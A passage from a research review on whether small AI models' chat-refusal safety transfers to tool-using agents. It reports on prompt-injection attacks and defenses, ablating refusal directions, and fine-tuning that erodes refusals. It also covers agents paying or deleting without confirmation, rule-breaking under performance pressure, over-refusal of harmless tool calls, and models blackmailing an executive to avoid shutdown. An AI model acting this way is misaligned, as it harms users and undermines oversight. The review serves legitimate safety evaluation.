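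Conversely, if the direction restrains a model, removing it (ablation) should produce more unsafe calls. Unsafe calls clearly rose only in Command R, from 12% to 18% of harmful requests. Mistral barely changed, and Qwen and Llama made fewer. Command R is the model whose direction passed the standard check, so its result deserves the most weight. Removing the direction halved its chat refusals and raised unsafe calls by six percentage points, which suggests a real but small causal link.

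### Directions taken from tool calls

A direction estimated from chat may be the wrong one for controlling actions. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead estimated a direction from unsafe tool calls. They sampled four responses from each model to every request, such as one to exclude job candidates from poor neighborhoods, and gave more weight to the activations of requests that produced more unsafe calls. Calls that only looked up information did not count as unsafe.

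Subtracting this direction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe calls by 44 percentage points when the researchers estimated and tested it in the same language, and by 20 points when they tested it in another. In Ministral 3 8B the reduction was about 5 points. Qwen3.5 9B made no relevant calls in the trials used to choose the strength of the subtraction, so there was nothing to reduce. In simulated environments that ran the calls, the subtraction also cut the share of Llama 3.1 8B's runs with an unsafe action from 59.5% to 41.5%.

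Across all the interventions, accuracy on ordinary function-calling tasks fell by at most 3 points. These tasks are a more lenient check than Gupta and colleagues' harmless requests, which used the same tools as the harmful ones. A model could pass this check and still refuse a lawful request to filter candidates.

The effect sizes are uncertain because every label came from a language model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. A control also raises doubts about how specific the directions are. When Bonás and colleagues reversed the procedure to increase unsafe calls in the 70B model, a direction transferred from the 8B model added 28 points, but one built from shuffled labels added 47. At least in that test, something other than the distinction between safe and unsafe calls affected the results.

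An intervention may change a model's general tendency to call tools. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal representations, extracted using a harness with a search engine, a calculator and Python. Subtracting this direction made the models less likely to call six tools that weren't used to extract it. Adding it made them call tools more often, and they still mostly picked the right one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* similarly describes calling as the default when a prompt contains a task, with other features suppressing the call when the user only wants an analysis. An intervention can therefore reduce unsafe calls just by reducing tool calls in general, as patching mostly did.

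In the *PRISM* experiments, compressing the weights to four bits increased unsafe tool calls in Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B but reduced them in Llama 3.1 8B. Safety results for the original weights therefore may not apply to a compressed copy, such as one run on a laptop.

### Which part of a request stops the call

Nawal and colleagues varied the request instead of the model. Each of the 147 requests that GPT-4o reworded for them had three separable parts: a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it), and a detail that made the request more specific (such as asking for step-by-step instructions). They tested every combination of harmful or neutral topic, harmful or neutral operation, and detail present or absent. The table gives average call rates for their seven small open-weight models.

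| | Neither topic nor detail | Topic only | Detail only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral operation | 86% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Harmful operation | 74% | 66% | 71% | 49% |

Adding the detail lowered the call rate by 7 points on average, about as much as adding the topic (8 points) and much less than making the operation harmful (19 points). The three changes also reinforced one another. Adding both the topic and the detail lowered the call rate by 5 points when the operation was neutral, but by 25 points when it was harmful.

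The decision to call therefore depends on what the user wants done, as a chat refusal should, but how much varies by model. The operation lowered the call rate by 40 points in Llama 3.2 3B, 35 in Granite 3.1 8B and 32 in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 3 in Mistral Nemo 12B. It raised the rate by 6 points in Mistral 7B. Among lightweight hosted models, it lowered the rate by 51 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

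The rewriting changed how vague the requests were as well as how harmful, since a request to "describe" something is vaguer than a request to make it. A second model checked the labeled parts and accepted all three in 86 of the 134 requests it could judge. The operation effect was still 19 points in those 86, so labeling errors don't explain it.

Nawal and colleagues also looked for the operation in the models' activations. When they removed the matching direction and tested on new requests, harmful calls rose by 2 to 10 points in four of the seven models. When they chose the layer using the same requests they tested on, the rise reached 51 points. Other activation results without a separate test set may be similarly inflated.

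### Training on refusals in plain text

About a third of the seven models' tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal, but the share ranged from none in Mistral 7B to 47% in Mistral Nemo. To test whether refusing and calling were linked, Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 160 examples without tools, 80 of them harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. They then gave the models the web tool and tested them on 296 other harmful requests.

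| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before → after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 90% → 28% | 96% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 85% → 30% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 51% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% → 28% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% → 99% | 100% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% → 0% | 0% |

In the first three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points while harmless calls stayed at 95% or above. This is the best evidence that chat safety can transfer to tool use, because the models had learned only to refuse in text. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls but lost about a fifth of its harmless ones. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen began repeating tool-call markers.

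A separate steering experiment supports the link between text refusal and tool calls. Nawal and colleagues estimated a text-refusal direction without tools, steered the models along it, and subtracted the effect of steering along a random direction. After this subtraction, the call rate fell by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, and rose by 12 in Qwen. The other three models gave no usable comparison. The effects of refusal training followed the same order, from the largest reduction in Mistral Nemo to an increase in Qwen. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Qwen's increase after training was a malfunction, but the matching order suggests that text refusal and tool calls are more tightly connected in some models than in others.

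The training experiment used only one run per model, with the same settings for all, so in another run a successful model might have failed or a failed one succeeded. It also didn't include models trained only on harmless answers for comparison. The collapse of Granite and Mistral 7B shows that training without tools can erode tool use in general, and this could also explain some of the reduction in the other models. The harmless test only asked for page summaries, which had already given a misleading picture of Mistral 7B. Asking the retrained models to fact-check a claim on a dangerous topic would show whether they distinguish harmful from harmless purposes or just avoid the topic.

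### Training for tool use

Developers more often train in the other direction, teaching a chat model to complete tasks with tools. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained three small open-weight models on harmless examples of web browsing and coding, and two lightweight hosted models on coding only. The table shows each model before and after training.

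| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

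Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but for different reasons. Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks even though it refused more of them, so it had probably become more capable. Llama on code tasks is the clearest case of a model becoming less cautious. Its success rate on harmless tasks stayed at 72%, while its completion rate on harmful ones rose by 23 percentage points and it refused far fewer of them. In most of the other rows, greater capability and reduced caution could both have contributed.

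The refusal rates here are for agent tasks, so they do not show whether a chat test would have caught the change. A later study, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), offers related evidence but is not a replication. It compared four fine-tuned models, one of them trained on ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset. All four got worse by similar amounts on text tests of hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. A buyer could not have identified the worst agent from those text tests, although the tests do not measure refusal.

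Hahm and colleagues also found that they could restore refusals in the fine-tuned models. They trained a classifier on activations from chat requests, including harmful ones from HarmBench, and steered the fine-tuned Llama along the direction the classifier had learned. Its refusal rate on harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 96%. This chat-derived direction changed the agent's behavior much more than the one Gupta and colleagues tested, but both caused over-refusal.

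A simpler intervention was to start each of the model's responses with the words "I can't". The fine-tuned Llama then refused every harmful web task, compared with none in the matching run without the prefix. Its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. The prefix had much less effect on code, where refusals of harmful tasks rose from 3% to 11% and the model still completed 48% of those tasks.

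A model generates each part of its response from the text before it, so a written refusal can influence an action only if it comes before that action. This may partly explain why forced refusals worked in web tasks while so many of the calls that Nawal and colleagues recorded came with a written refusal.

Hahm and colleagues then searched automatically for better opening phrases. The best ones raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. The Llama web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks when a phrase was placed at the start of its reply, but only 14% when one was placed at the end of the user's request.

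### Refusal templates in tool-use data

Refusals in training data can also suppress harmless tool calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on their own simulated office tasks and three public collections of tool-use examples. The model succeeded 99% of the time on their office tasks, but its accuracy on the standard part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model writes the right call, dropped from 88.0% to 31.4%.

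Accuracy fell because hundreds of the public examples contained refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", which the model learned to reproduce. It answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without calling a tool, and in 255 of those answers it denied having the tool that the prompt had just provided. Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 examples with such phrases and limited the number that began without a tool call. Accuracy then recovered to 84.8%.

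These refusals were about missing tools, not harm, so they are not evidence about safety training itself. But they show how easily a small model can learn to refuse as a general habit. The damaged model might have looked very safe to a tester who gave it only harmful requests.

Removing the templates made the model worse at declining when none of the available tools fit the request. Its success rate on such prompts was 75%, down from 89% before fine-tuning. Kovalenko and Redchych then added 1,500 examples of declining in that situation, which raised the figure to 90%. But in a simulated shop that the model had not trained on, it now paid, canceled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks, compared with 24 before the examples were added and 7 for the original model.

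### What is causal

The AUC figures and the rate at which written refusals accompany tool calls are both correlations. They could look the same if a model's recognition of harm influenced its words and its calls separately, with neither affecting the other.

Text-only refusal training, steering with a chat-derived direction and a forced opening phrase each reduced harmful actions in at least one small model, so changing how a model refuses can change how it acts. Patching suggests that the loss of one particular signal accounts for only a minority of unsafe calls in most models. Several of these methods also stopped useful calls, so part of their effect comes from discouraging tool use in general.

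Changing a model's refusals can change its tool calls, but that does not make chat scores a good way to compare models. Nawal and colleagues' steering effects ranged from −71 to +12 points, so the same gain in chat refusal could make one agent much safer and do nothing for another. None of these studies trained a model to several levels of chat refusal and measured its unsafe calls and harmless tool use at each level, which would be a more direct test.

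## Harm done on requests that no model should refuse

Most of the experiments so far began with a harmful request. Agents also do harm while carrying out harmless requests, such as summarizing an inbox or moving a meeting. Declining them would be over-refusal, so a model can have a perfect chat-refusal score and still do a lot of this harm. The harm can come from an instruction that an outsider planted, from carelessness, or from a conflict between the agent's goal and a rule.

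### Prompt injection

An agent that reads email or web pages also reads whatever strangers have put there, including instructions planted for a prompt injection.

InjecAgent tests a single moment. It gives the model a harmless request and a tool result that already contains the planted instruction, then checks whether the model's next calls carry that instruction out. AgentDojo has the agent work through a whole task in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank or travel service. It combines 97 harmless tasks with various attacker goals to make 949 pairs. In 929 of them the attacker needs the agent to call a tool, and over those pairs

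$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal}}{\text{pairs tested}}.$$

A model that writes malformed tool calls scores well on this measure because those calls have no effect, whether they were meant to serve the user or the attacker. InjecAgent's usual score avoids this problem by counting only valid outputs, but a weak model's score can then be based on a minority of its runs, as Llama 3.1 8B's was in the July audit. A harness that repaired that model's malformed calls could raise its real attack success rate from 26% toward 68%.

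#### Small models without a defense

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The table shows how those 13 performed under attack with no defense.

| Small model | Completed the user's task | Achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.2% | 6.8% |
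| Gemma 4 E4B | 41.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.4% | 12.3% |
| LFM2.5 2.6B | 68.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 47.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 50.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 80.9% | 20.6% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63.4% | 38.4% |

Within a family, the larger models were easier to hijack. Attack success rose from 7% for Qwen3 1.7B to 30% for Qwen3 32B, and from under 1% to 38% across the three Gemma 4 models. Part of the reason is skill, since an agent that can't book a hotel can't book one for an attacker. The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.51.

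Skill only partly explains how often models carried out attacks. Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3 8B completed about the same share of their users' tasks, but Qwen3 8B carried out 181 of the 929 attacks and Gemma 4 E2B carried out 6. Qwen3.5 9B, the most capable model in the table, carried out a third as many attacks as Gemma 4 12B.

#### Defenses that the model writes itself

Several defenses use ordinary code to block calls that the user did not ask for. In four of the defenses that Xu and colleagues tested, the code relies on the agent's own model to specify what the user did ask for. In Progent, the model writes a policy listing the calls it may make. In IPIGuard, the model draws up a graph of planned calls before it reads any outside material, and in DRIFT it writes a plan and a checklist of permitted arguments. In CaMeL, the model writes a program, which an interpreter runs while tracking where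 each value came from.

The attack figures below cover the 13 small models, which together faced 12,077 attacks under each defense. The last column gives the average for all 15 models on tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Small models with at least one successful attack | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1,833 | 59.4% |
| Progent | 12 | 522 | 43.8% |
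| IPIGuard | 11 | 363 | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 9 | 175 | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 3 | 20 | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 28.1% |

Policies written by small models let attacks through in 12 of 13 cases. They also interfered with legitimate work, as the last column shows. For Llama 3.1 8B, two of the defenses increased the number of successful attacks, from 33 with no defense to 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard.

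The four small models with no successful attack under DRIFT completed only 5% to 10% of their users' tasks, so they were safe mainly because they did almost nothing. Under CaMeL, when a model writes a bad program, the program usually doesn't run, and the user's task isn't completed. This happened in more than 15% of runs for 8 of the 15 models, and in 68% for Granite 4.2 8B.

Progent let through 3% of attacks on Qwen3 1.7B and 14% on Qwen3 32B. The larger model did worse because it attempted more of what the attackers wanted, and its policies were no better at stopping those attempts.

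CapLite, the defense that Xu and colleagues propose, takes the security decisions away from the model:

1. Code reads the tool descriptions and works out which tools change something and which arguments decide who or what is affected, such as a recipient, an account or an amount.
2. The model sees only the user's request and commits to a list of changes before it reads any outside material.
3. The model looks up what it needs, using tools that only read.
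4. Code lets each planned change through only if every one of those arguments appears in the user's request.

No planted instruction can add a payment to the list or send an existing one to a different account. Both restrictions mattered in a test on eight of the models, where 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the model could add changes after reading, and 106 succeeded without the final check.

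However, CapLite makes the agent much less useful. When asked to pay a bill whose amount appears only in an email, it has to stop and ask, which the test counts as a failure. Such cases explain only 8% to 12% of the failures, while in 43% of the failures the small model's plan left out a change that the task required. The protection is also incomplete, because a planted instruction can still influence dates, the wording of a message and what the agent tells the user. In the remaining 20 pairs, the attacker's goal is only to get a particular sentence into the final answer, and CapLite does not defend against this.

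CapLite also assumes that nobody has tampered with the tools or their documentation. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when someone has. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for a type of task, often written by strangers. The benchmark has 155 cases built on 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, but the skill or the files around it steer the agent toward something unsafe, such as leaking data or hiding its actions from a log. Each case has its own program that checks the files and records the agent leaves behind for traces of the unsafe act. Jin and colleagues found that the tampering consistently led agents running on strong models to act unsafely, in ways that varied with the combination of model and harness.

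### Careless action

An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, by deleting the wrong file or paying a bill twice. To score this automatically, a tester needs a general definition of a careless call. In EffectWorld, the simulated office and shop that Kovalenko and Redchych built to train and test small agents, each tool comes with a declaration of what it does to the world:

- A **pure** tool only computes something, such as the date of next Friday.
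- A **read** tool looks something up.
- A **write** tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, such as creating a calendar event.
- A **destructive** tool does something irreversible. This includes sending email, because the recipients will have read it.

The declaration also states which records the tool touches and whether a repeated call would duplicate the action, as sending an email twice would but moving a meeting to 3 p.m. twice would not. After a run, a program replays the agent's calls and checks them against three rules. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not have repeated a write that duplicates an action, and the agent must have read each record before changing it. The same rules work for any tool with a declaration, so nobody has to write a test for each task or rely on a model as judge.

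The original Qwen3 4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks, although its system prompt required confirmation for anything irreversible. It requested confirmation before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending email. In 10% of tasks, it changed something unrelated to the request.

Fine-tuning on office tasks almost eliminated these violations in the office, but the model still guessed when a request was unclear. When two contacts shared a first name, neither the original model nor any fine-tuned version asked which one the user meant. One version invited the wrong person to the meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. When two events shared a title and differed only by date, it deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 tasks.

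The habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over to the unfamiliar shop either. Fine-tuning increased unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in Qwen3 4B and three other small models.

| Small model | Shop tasks completed, before → after | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13% → 54% | 1 → 45 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14% → 40% | 2 → 6 |
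| Falcon3 3B | 8% → 35% | 2 → 39 |

The original models' low counts mostly reflect how little they could do. Phi-4-mini rarely produced a tool call that the software could parse. It therefore scored 100% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard for declining when no tool fits, because the leaderboard counts any answer without a readable call as a correct decline. With a more lenient parser, its score fell to 87.5%. Once these models learned to use tools, they began to spend the user's money without asking. In one shop run, a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B paid for an item without confirmation, then paid a second time after the user objected to the wording of its answer.

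Larger models also repeat writes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

The EffectWorld counts are probably too low in one respect, because the simulated user approves every proposal it recognizes, even one to delete the wrong thing. An agent that asks to do the wrong thing therefore counts as careful.

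#### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for carelessness in everyday errands. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and each comes with a folder of messy, sometimes contradictory files. A typical request is to choose a restaurant for the evening or check a freight bill. Written criteria cover whether the agent did the work correctly and whether it avoided harmful steps, such as recommending a duplicate payment or exposing a private record.

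Of 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety criterion, so a buyer who checked only correctness would have missed these failures. The November version of the study, which had 12 models instead of 19, had a slightly lower rate of 9.9% (2,589 of 26,151 runs).

The study includes no small open-weight models, which Koc and colleagues plan to test later. Price is a rough substitute for size. Five of the models cost $0.15 or less per million input tokens. Among their correct runs, the rate of safety failures was 8% for GPT-6 Luna, 12% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19% for Inkling 2 Small and 23% for both Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The other 14 models ranged from 4% to 21%.

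GPT-6 Luna's 8% is misleading because it is based only on the runs in which the model did the work correctly. Those were about a fifth of its runs, presumably on the easier tasks, so the 8% covers a different set of tasks from the other models' figures. Across all its runs, Luna failed a safety criterion 21% of the time, twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Two things suggest that the overall rate of 11.2% overstates the harm. Some criteria penalize omissions. In one planning task, 76% of runs failed because the plan did not account for picking up a child from school. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also seems to have been too strict on safety. When people rechecked a sample of its decisions, they confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 safety failures. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), the judge also gave both a pass and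 a fail to six of 40 unchanged submissions when it graded them repeatedly.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests for careless acts that break no written rule, using 110 harmless workplace requests that require some tact. In one, a manager asks the agent to schedule a talk about an employee's departure, and the agent has to keep the news out of the title of a shared calendar invitation. Each model attempted every task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lightweight hosted model, was safe on all five attempts for 24% of the tasks, compared with 73% for GPT-6 Astra, 37% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates are lower than ordinary office work would produce, because the researchers built the set from tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs.

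More capable models tend to do less accidental harm. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reran a 2024 test of office tasks and found that unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, had fallen from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. The models that finished the most tasks also did the least damage. In the AgentDojo results above, however, attacks succeeded more often against more capable models. A small model may therefore look safer than a large one on an injection test but do more accidental damage in ordinary use.

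### Harmful choices under pressure

An agent may do harm on a harmless request through carelessness, but it may also knowingly break a rule to reach its goal.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, built EconSafeBench to test this in simulated jobs such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. Many of the rules in these jobs come from real regulations. Each of the 828 cases puts one of three kinds of pressure on the agent to break a rule. In the first, the agent has a performance goal and nobody suggests breaking the rule. In the second, the user asks the agent to break it. In the third, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else, such as a manager or client, pushes for the violation. A chat-refusal score could reflect only how a model responds to the second kind. The table shows how often each model broke the rule when it acted.

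| Model | Performance goal only | User asks for the violation | Someone else pushes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (small) | 29.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (lightweight hosted) | 22.9% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| o3-mini (lightweight hosted) | 18.0% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (lightweight hosted) | 13.8% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |

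Qwen2.5 7B, the only small open-weight model among the eight tested, had the highest overall rate at 40.6%. The rate excludes runs in which the agent took no action, so failing to act does not lower it.

The four smaller models committed more violations when explicitly asked to than when given only a performance goal. The reverse was true in one type of case, where portfolio agents had a limit on risky holdings. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when users asked them to, so all eight would have received a perfect score on a test of whether they refuse such requests. But when they had only a return target to meet, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time, and two others more than 30%.

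Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds, raising the performance target after every ten. In the portfolio job, no agent broke the limit in the first ten rounds. The next target was too high to reach within the rules, and Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-5.4 mini, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 then broke the limit in every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke it least often, in 20% of those rounds. No agent broke the limit when the target stayed at its original level. The rising target caused the violations, and a test of only ten rounds would have missed them.

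In the wage-setting job, the last target was below the legal minimum wage. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini paid illegal wages in two thirds of the final rounds and o3-mini in just under half, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 also never paid illegal wages, but Qwen3-Max did every time.

#### The same tool under a milder name

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to measure willingness to do harm separately from skill. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools for completing it. One is safe but always returns an error, and the other comes with an explicit warning about its harmful consequences. Choosing the harmful tool takes no more skill than choosing the safe one. The agent can keep trying the safe tool, give up or use the harmful one, while messages add pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of money or a threat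 to the agent's survival.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a lightweight hosted model, scored 15.8% for choosing harmful tools. Its score rose to 59.3% when the tools were given harmless-sounding names, although their functions and warnings stayed the same. In one example, a name about forcing privilege escalation was replaced with one about enabling direct access to logs. Much of the model's apparent caution was therefore a reaction to alarming words. A model could score well on a chat test made of blunt requests by reacting the same way.

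Among the larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%. Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability had little to do with how often a model chose the harmful tool.

#### Blackmail by small models

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues gave an AI agent access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that a new executive was about to shut the agent down and was having an affair. Frontier models threatened to expose the affair in 80% to 96% of runs. The online post *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes the same test on seven smaller models, with 100 runs each. Five of them meet this report's definition of small. The third column shows how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the affair as leverage, and the last column shows the results after the testers added three lines to the system prompt saying that all strategies were acceptable.

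| Small model | Blackmailed | Mentioned leverage | Blackmailed with permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 95% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 99% | 68% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The two larger models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, blackmailed in 4% and 3% of runs. Model size was a poor predictor of blackmail, as it was of refusals.

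### What a zero means

A rate of zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The three zeros in the table also seem to have different causes.

With the permissive prompt, Phi-4 mentioned the affair as leverage in 56% of runs but used it only once, which looks like restraint. Llama 3 8B seems to have been unable to use it, since its output became incoherent when the testers added the permissive lines, possibly because the prompt had grown too long for it.

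Qwen 2.5 7B's results are harder to interpret. The post groups it with Phi-4 because its answers were coherent and well reasoned. But leverage came up in only 8% of its runs, and a model can write a sensible email about a shutdown without connecting the affair to its own situation. Its EconSafeBench results are also evidence against a general reluctance to do harm. It had the worst record of all eight models on that benchmark, where the rule is often just a number in the instructions. The most likely explanation is that it missed the opportunity for blackmail, but the evidence does not prove this.

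The leverage column is unreliable because it comes from a keyword search. The published percentages imply that two of Llama 3.1 70B's three blackmail runs contained none of the keywords. Qwen 2.5 7B may therefore have noticed the opportunity more than 8% of the time.

A tester could resolve this with a comprehension check, which would serve the same purpose as the benign controls used for harmful tasks. After each run, the tester would ask the model what the emails reveal about the executive and who could use that information. If the model answered correctly and had still written a polite email, the zero would be evidence of restraint. If it could not answer, the run would not show how the model behaves when it does understand.

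### From fictional scenarios to real use

The blackmail scenario is contrived, since an agent in a real office would rarely find evidence of an affair and notice of its own shutdown in the same inbox. The blackmail rate also depends heavily on the scenario's details. When the scenario included only the threat of shutdown, or only a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new direction, the rate was 0% or 1% for the three models tested. Adding a system prompt instruction to protect human safety cut Ministral 8B's rate from 18% to 8%, while the permissive lines raised it to 68%. Because the rate varies so much, no single figure can estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in a real office.

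The effect of the system prompt probably carries over better than the rates do, because developers do tell agents to use every available tool and do whatever the task requires, although usually in milder terms than these. The results for Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 12B are a reason to test a small model with the system prompt it will have in deployment.

The other two pressure tests are artificial in different ways. PropensityBench makes the safe tool fail every time, so an agent can finish its task only by doing harm. Real tools fail too, but a person could usually fix them or extend the deadline. EconSafeBench's rising targets are more realistic, since companies do set goals that employees can't meet within the rules. But its simulated markets are simple, and its agents can't negotiate the target with a manager.

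The careless mistakes in EffectWorld and ShellBench happened without any such plot, on requests to send an email, buy an item or check a bill. Tests of this kind therefore indicate more directly what a small agent will get wrong in daily use. The pressure tests are better for finding out whether a model can do something seriously wrong at all, and which instructions make that more likely.

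## Evidence from real users' requests

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the harmful requests or instructed models to write them, so the experiment's design influenced what the requests looked like. For example, Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts name the tools to use, which a person planning a fraud might never do. Requests from real users avoid this problem but have others.

### Arena's safety leaderboard

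Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks models by the votes of users who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On December 3, 2026, it published its first leaderboard for agent safety, a preview limited to open-weight models.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI models. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy, and a model should refuse all of them. Each of the 15 models received every request five times, which makes 3,675 runs per model and 55,125 in total. The runs took place in a sandbox with no network connection or access to real accounts. Other models then judged whether each run had helped with the request.

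On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, 44.2%.

The safest of these models, Inkling 2 Small, is large despite its name. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives its size as 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up about 300 gigabytes. 凤凰网 names only these three of the 15 models and gives no sizes for Kimi or MiniMax. "Flash" often means a lighter model, but as Inkling shows, names can mislead about size. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to real requests than about small models in particular.

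Inkling's low rate also doesn't make it a careful agent in general, because it had safety failures more often than average on ShellBench's everyday errands.

The models complied more often with fraud requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). They may recognize hacking more easily or fail at it more often. The judges looked at whether a run had helped, so a failed attack could count as safe, which would inflate a weak model's safety score most. 凤凰网 gives no separate figure for privacy, the concern behind many of the forbidden calls in the matched experiments.

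The requests came from real users, but they may not be typical. Many people use Arena to test models, and some may have asked for something harmful just to see the response. It is also unclear whether the users were chatting or working with an agent. A request typed into a chat window may have called for a written answer, and a model with a sandbox might handle it differently.

The 15% is also a share of harmful requests only. The 735 requests equal one for every 245 conversations. If Arena had found every harmful request in the sample, and each came from a different conversation, a 15% compliance rate would mean harmful help in about six of every 10,000 conversations. The true figure could be higher, because Arena may have left out many.

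### Runs that open with a tool call

In the result closest to this report's question, models ended up complying in 26.9% of the runs they began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of the runs they began with text.

These figures imply that about half of the runs opened with a tool call. If $x$ is that share, then

$$0.269x + 0.021(1-x) = 0.15,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.52$. Those runs would account for about 93% of all compliance. Even so, almost three quarters of the runs that opened with a tool call did not end in compliance, so the first call was often harmless or led nowhere.

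The models chose their own openings, so 2.1% and 26.9% can't simply be treated as the chat result and the agent result, even though a model in a chat test can only open with text. A model that is going to refuse will usually write the refusal straight away, while one that is going to help will often start work. The opening may therefore be an early sign of the outcome rather than a cause of it.

Differences between models could produce the same pattern. Suppose one model complies with 40% of requests and opens with a tool call 90% of the time, while another complies with 2% and opens with a tool call 10% of the time. Even if the opening doesn't affect whether either model complies, pooling their runs would give a compliance rate of 36% after a tool call and 6% after text. Differences between requests could also produce the pattern if innocent-looking requests lead to both more immediate tool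 calls and more compliance.

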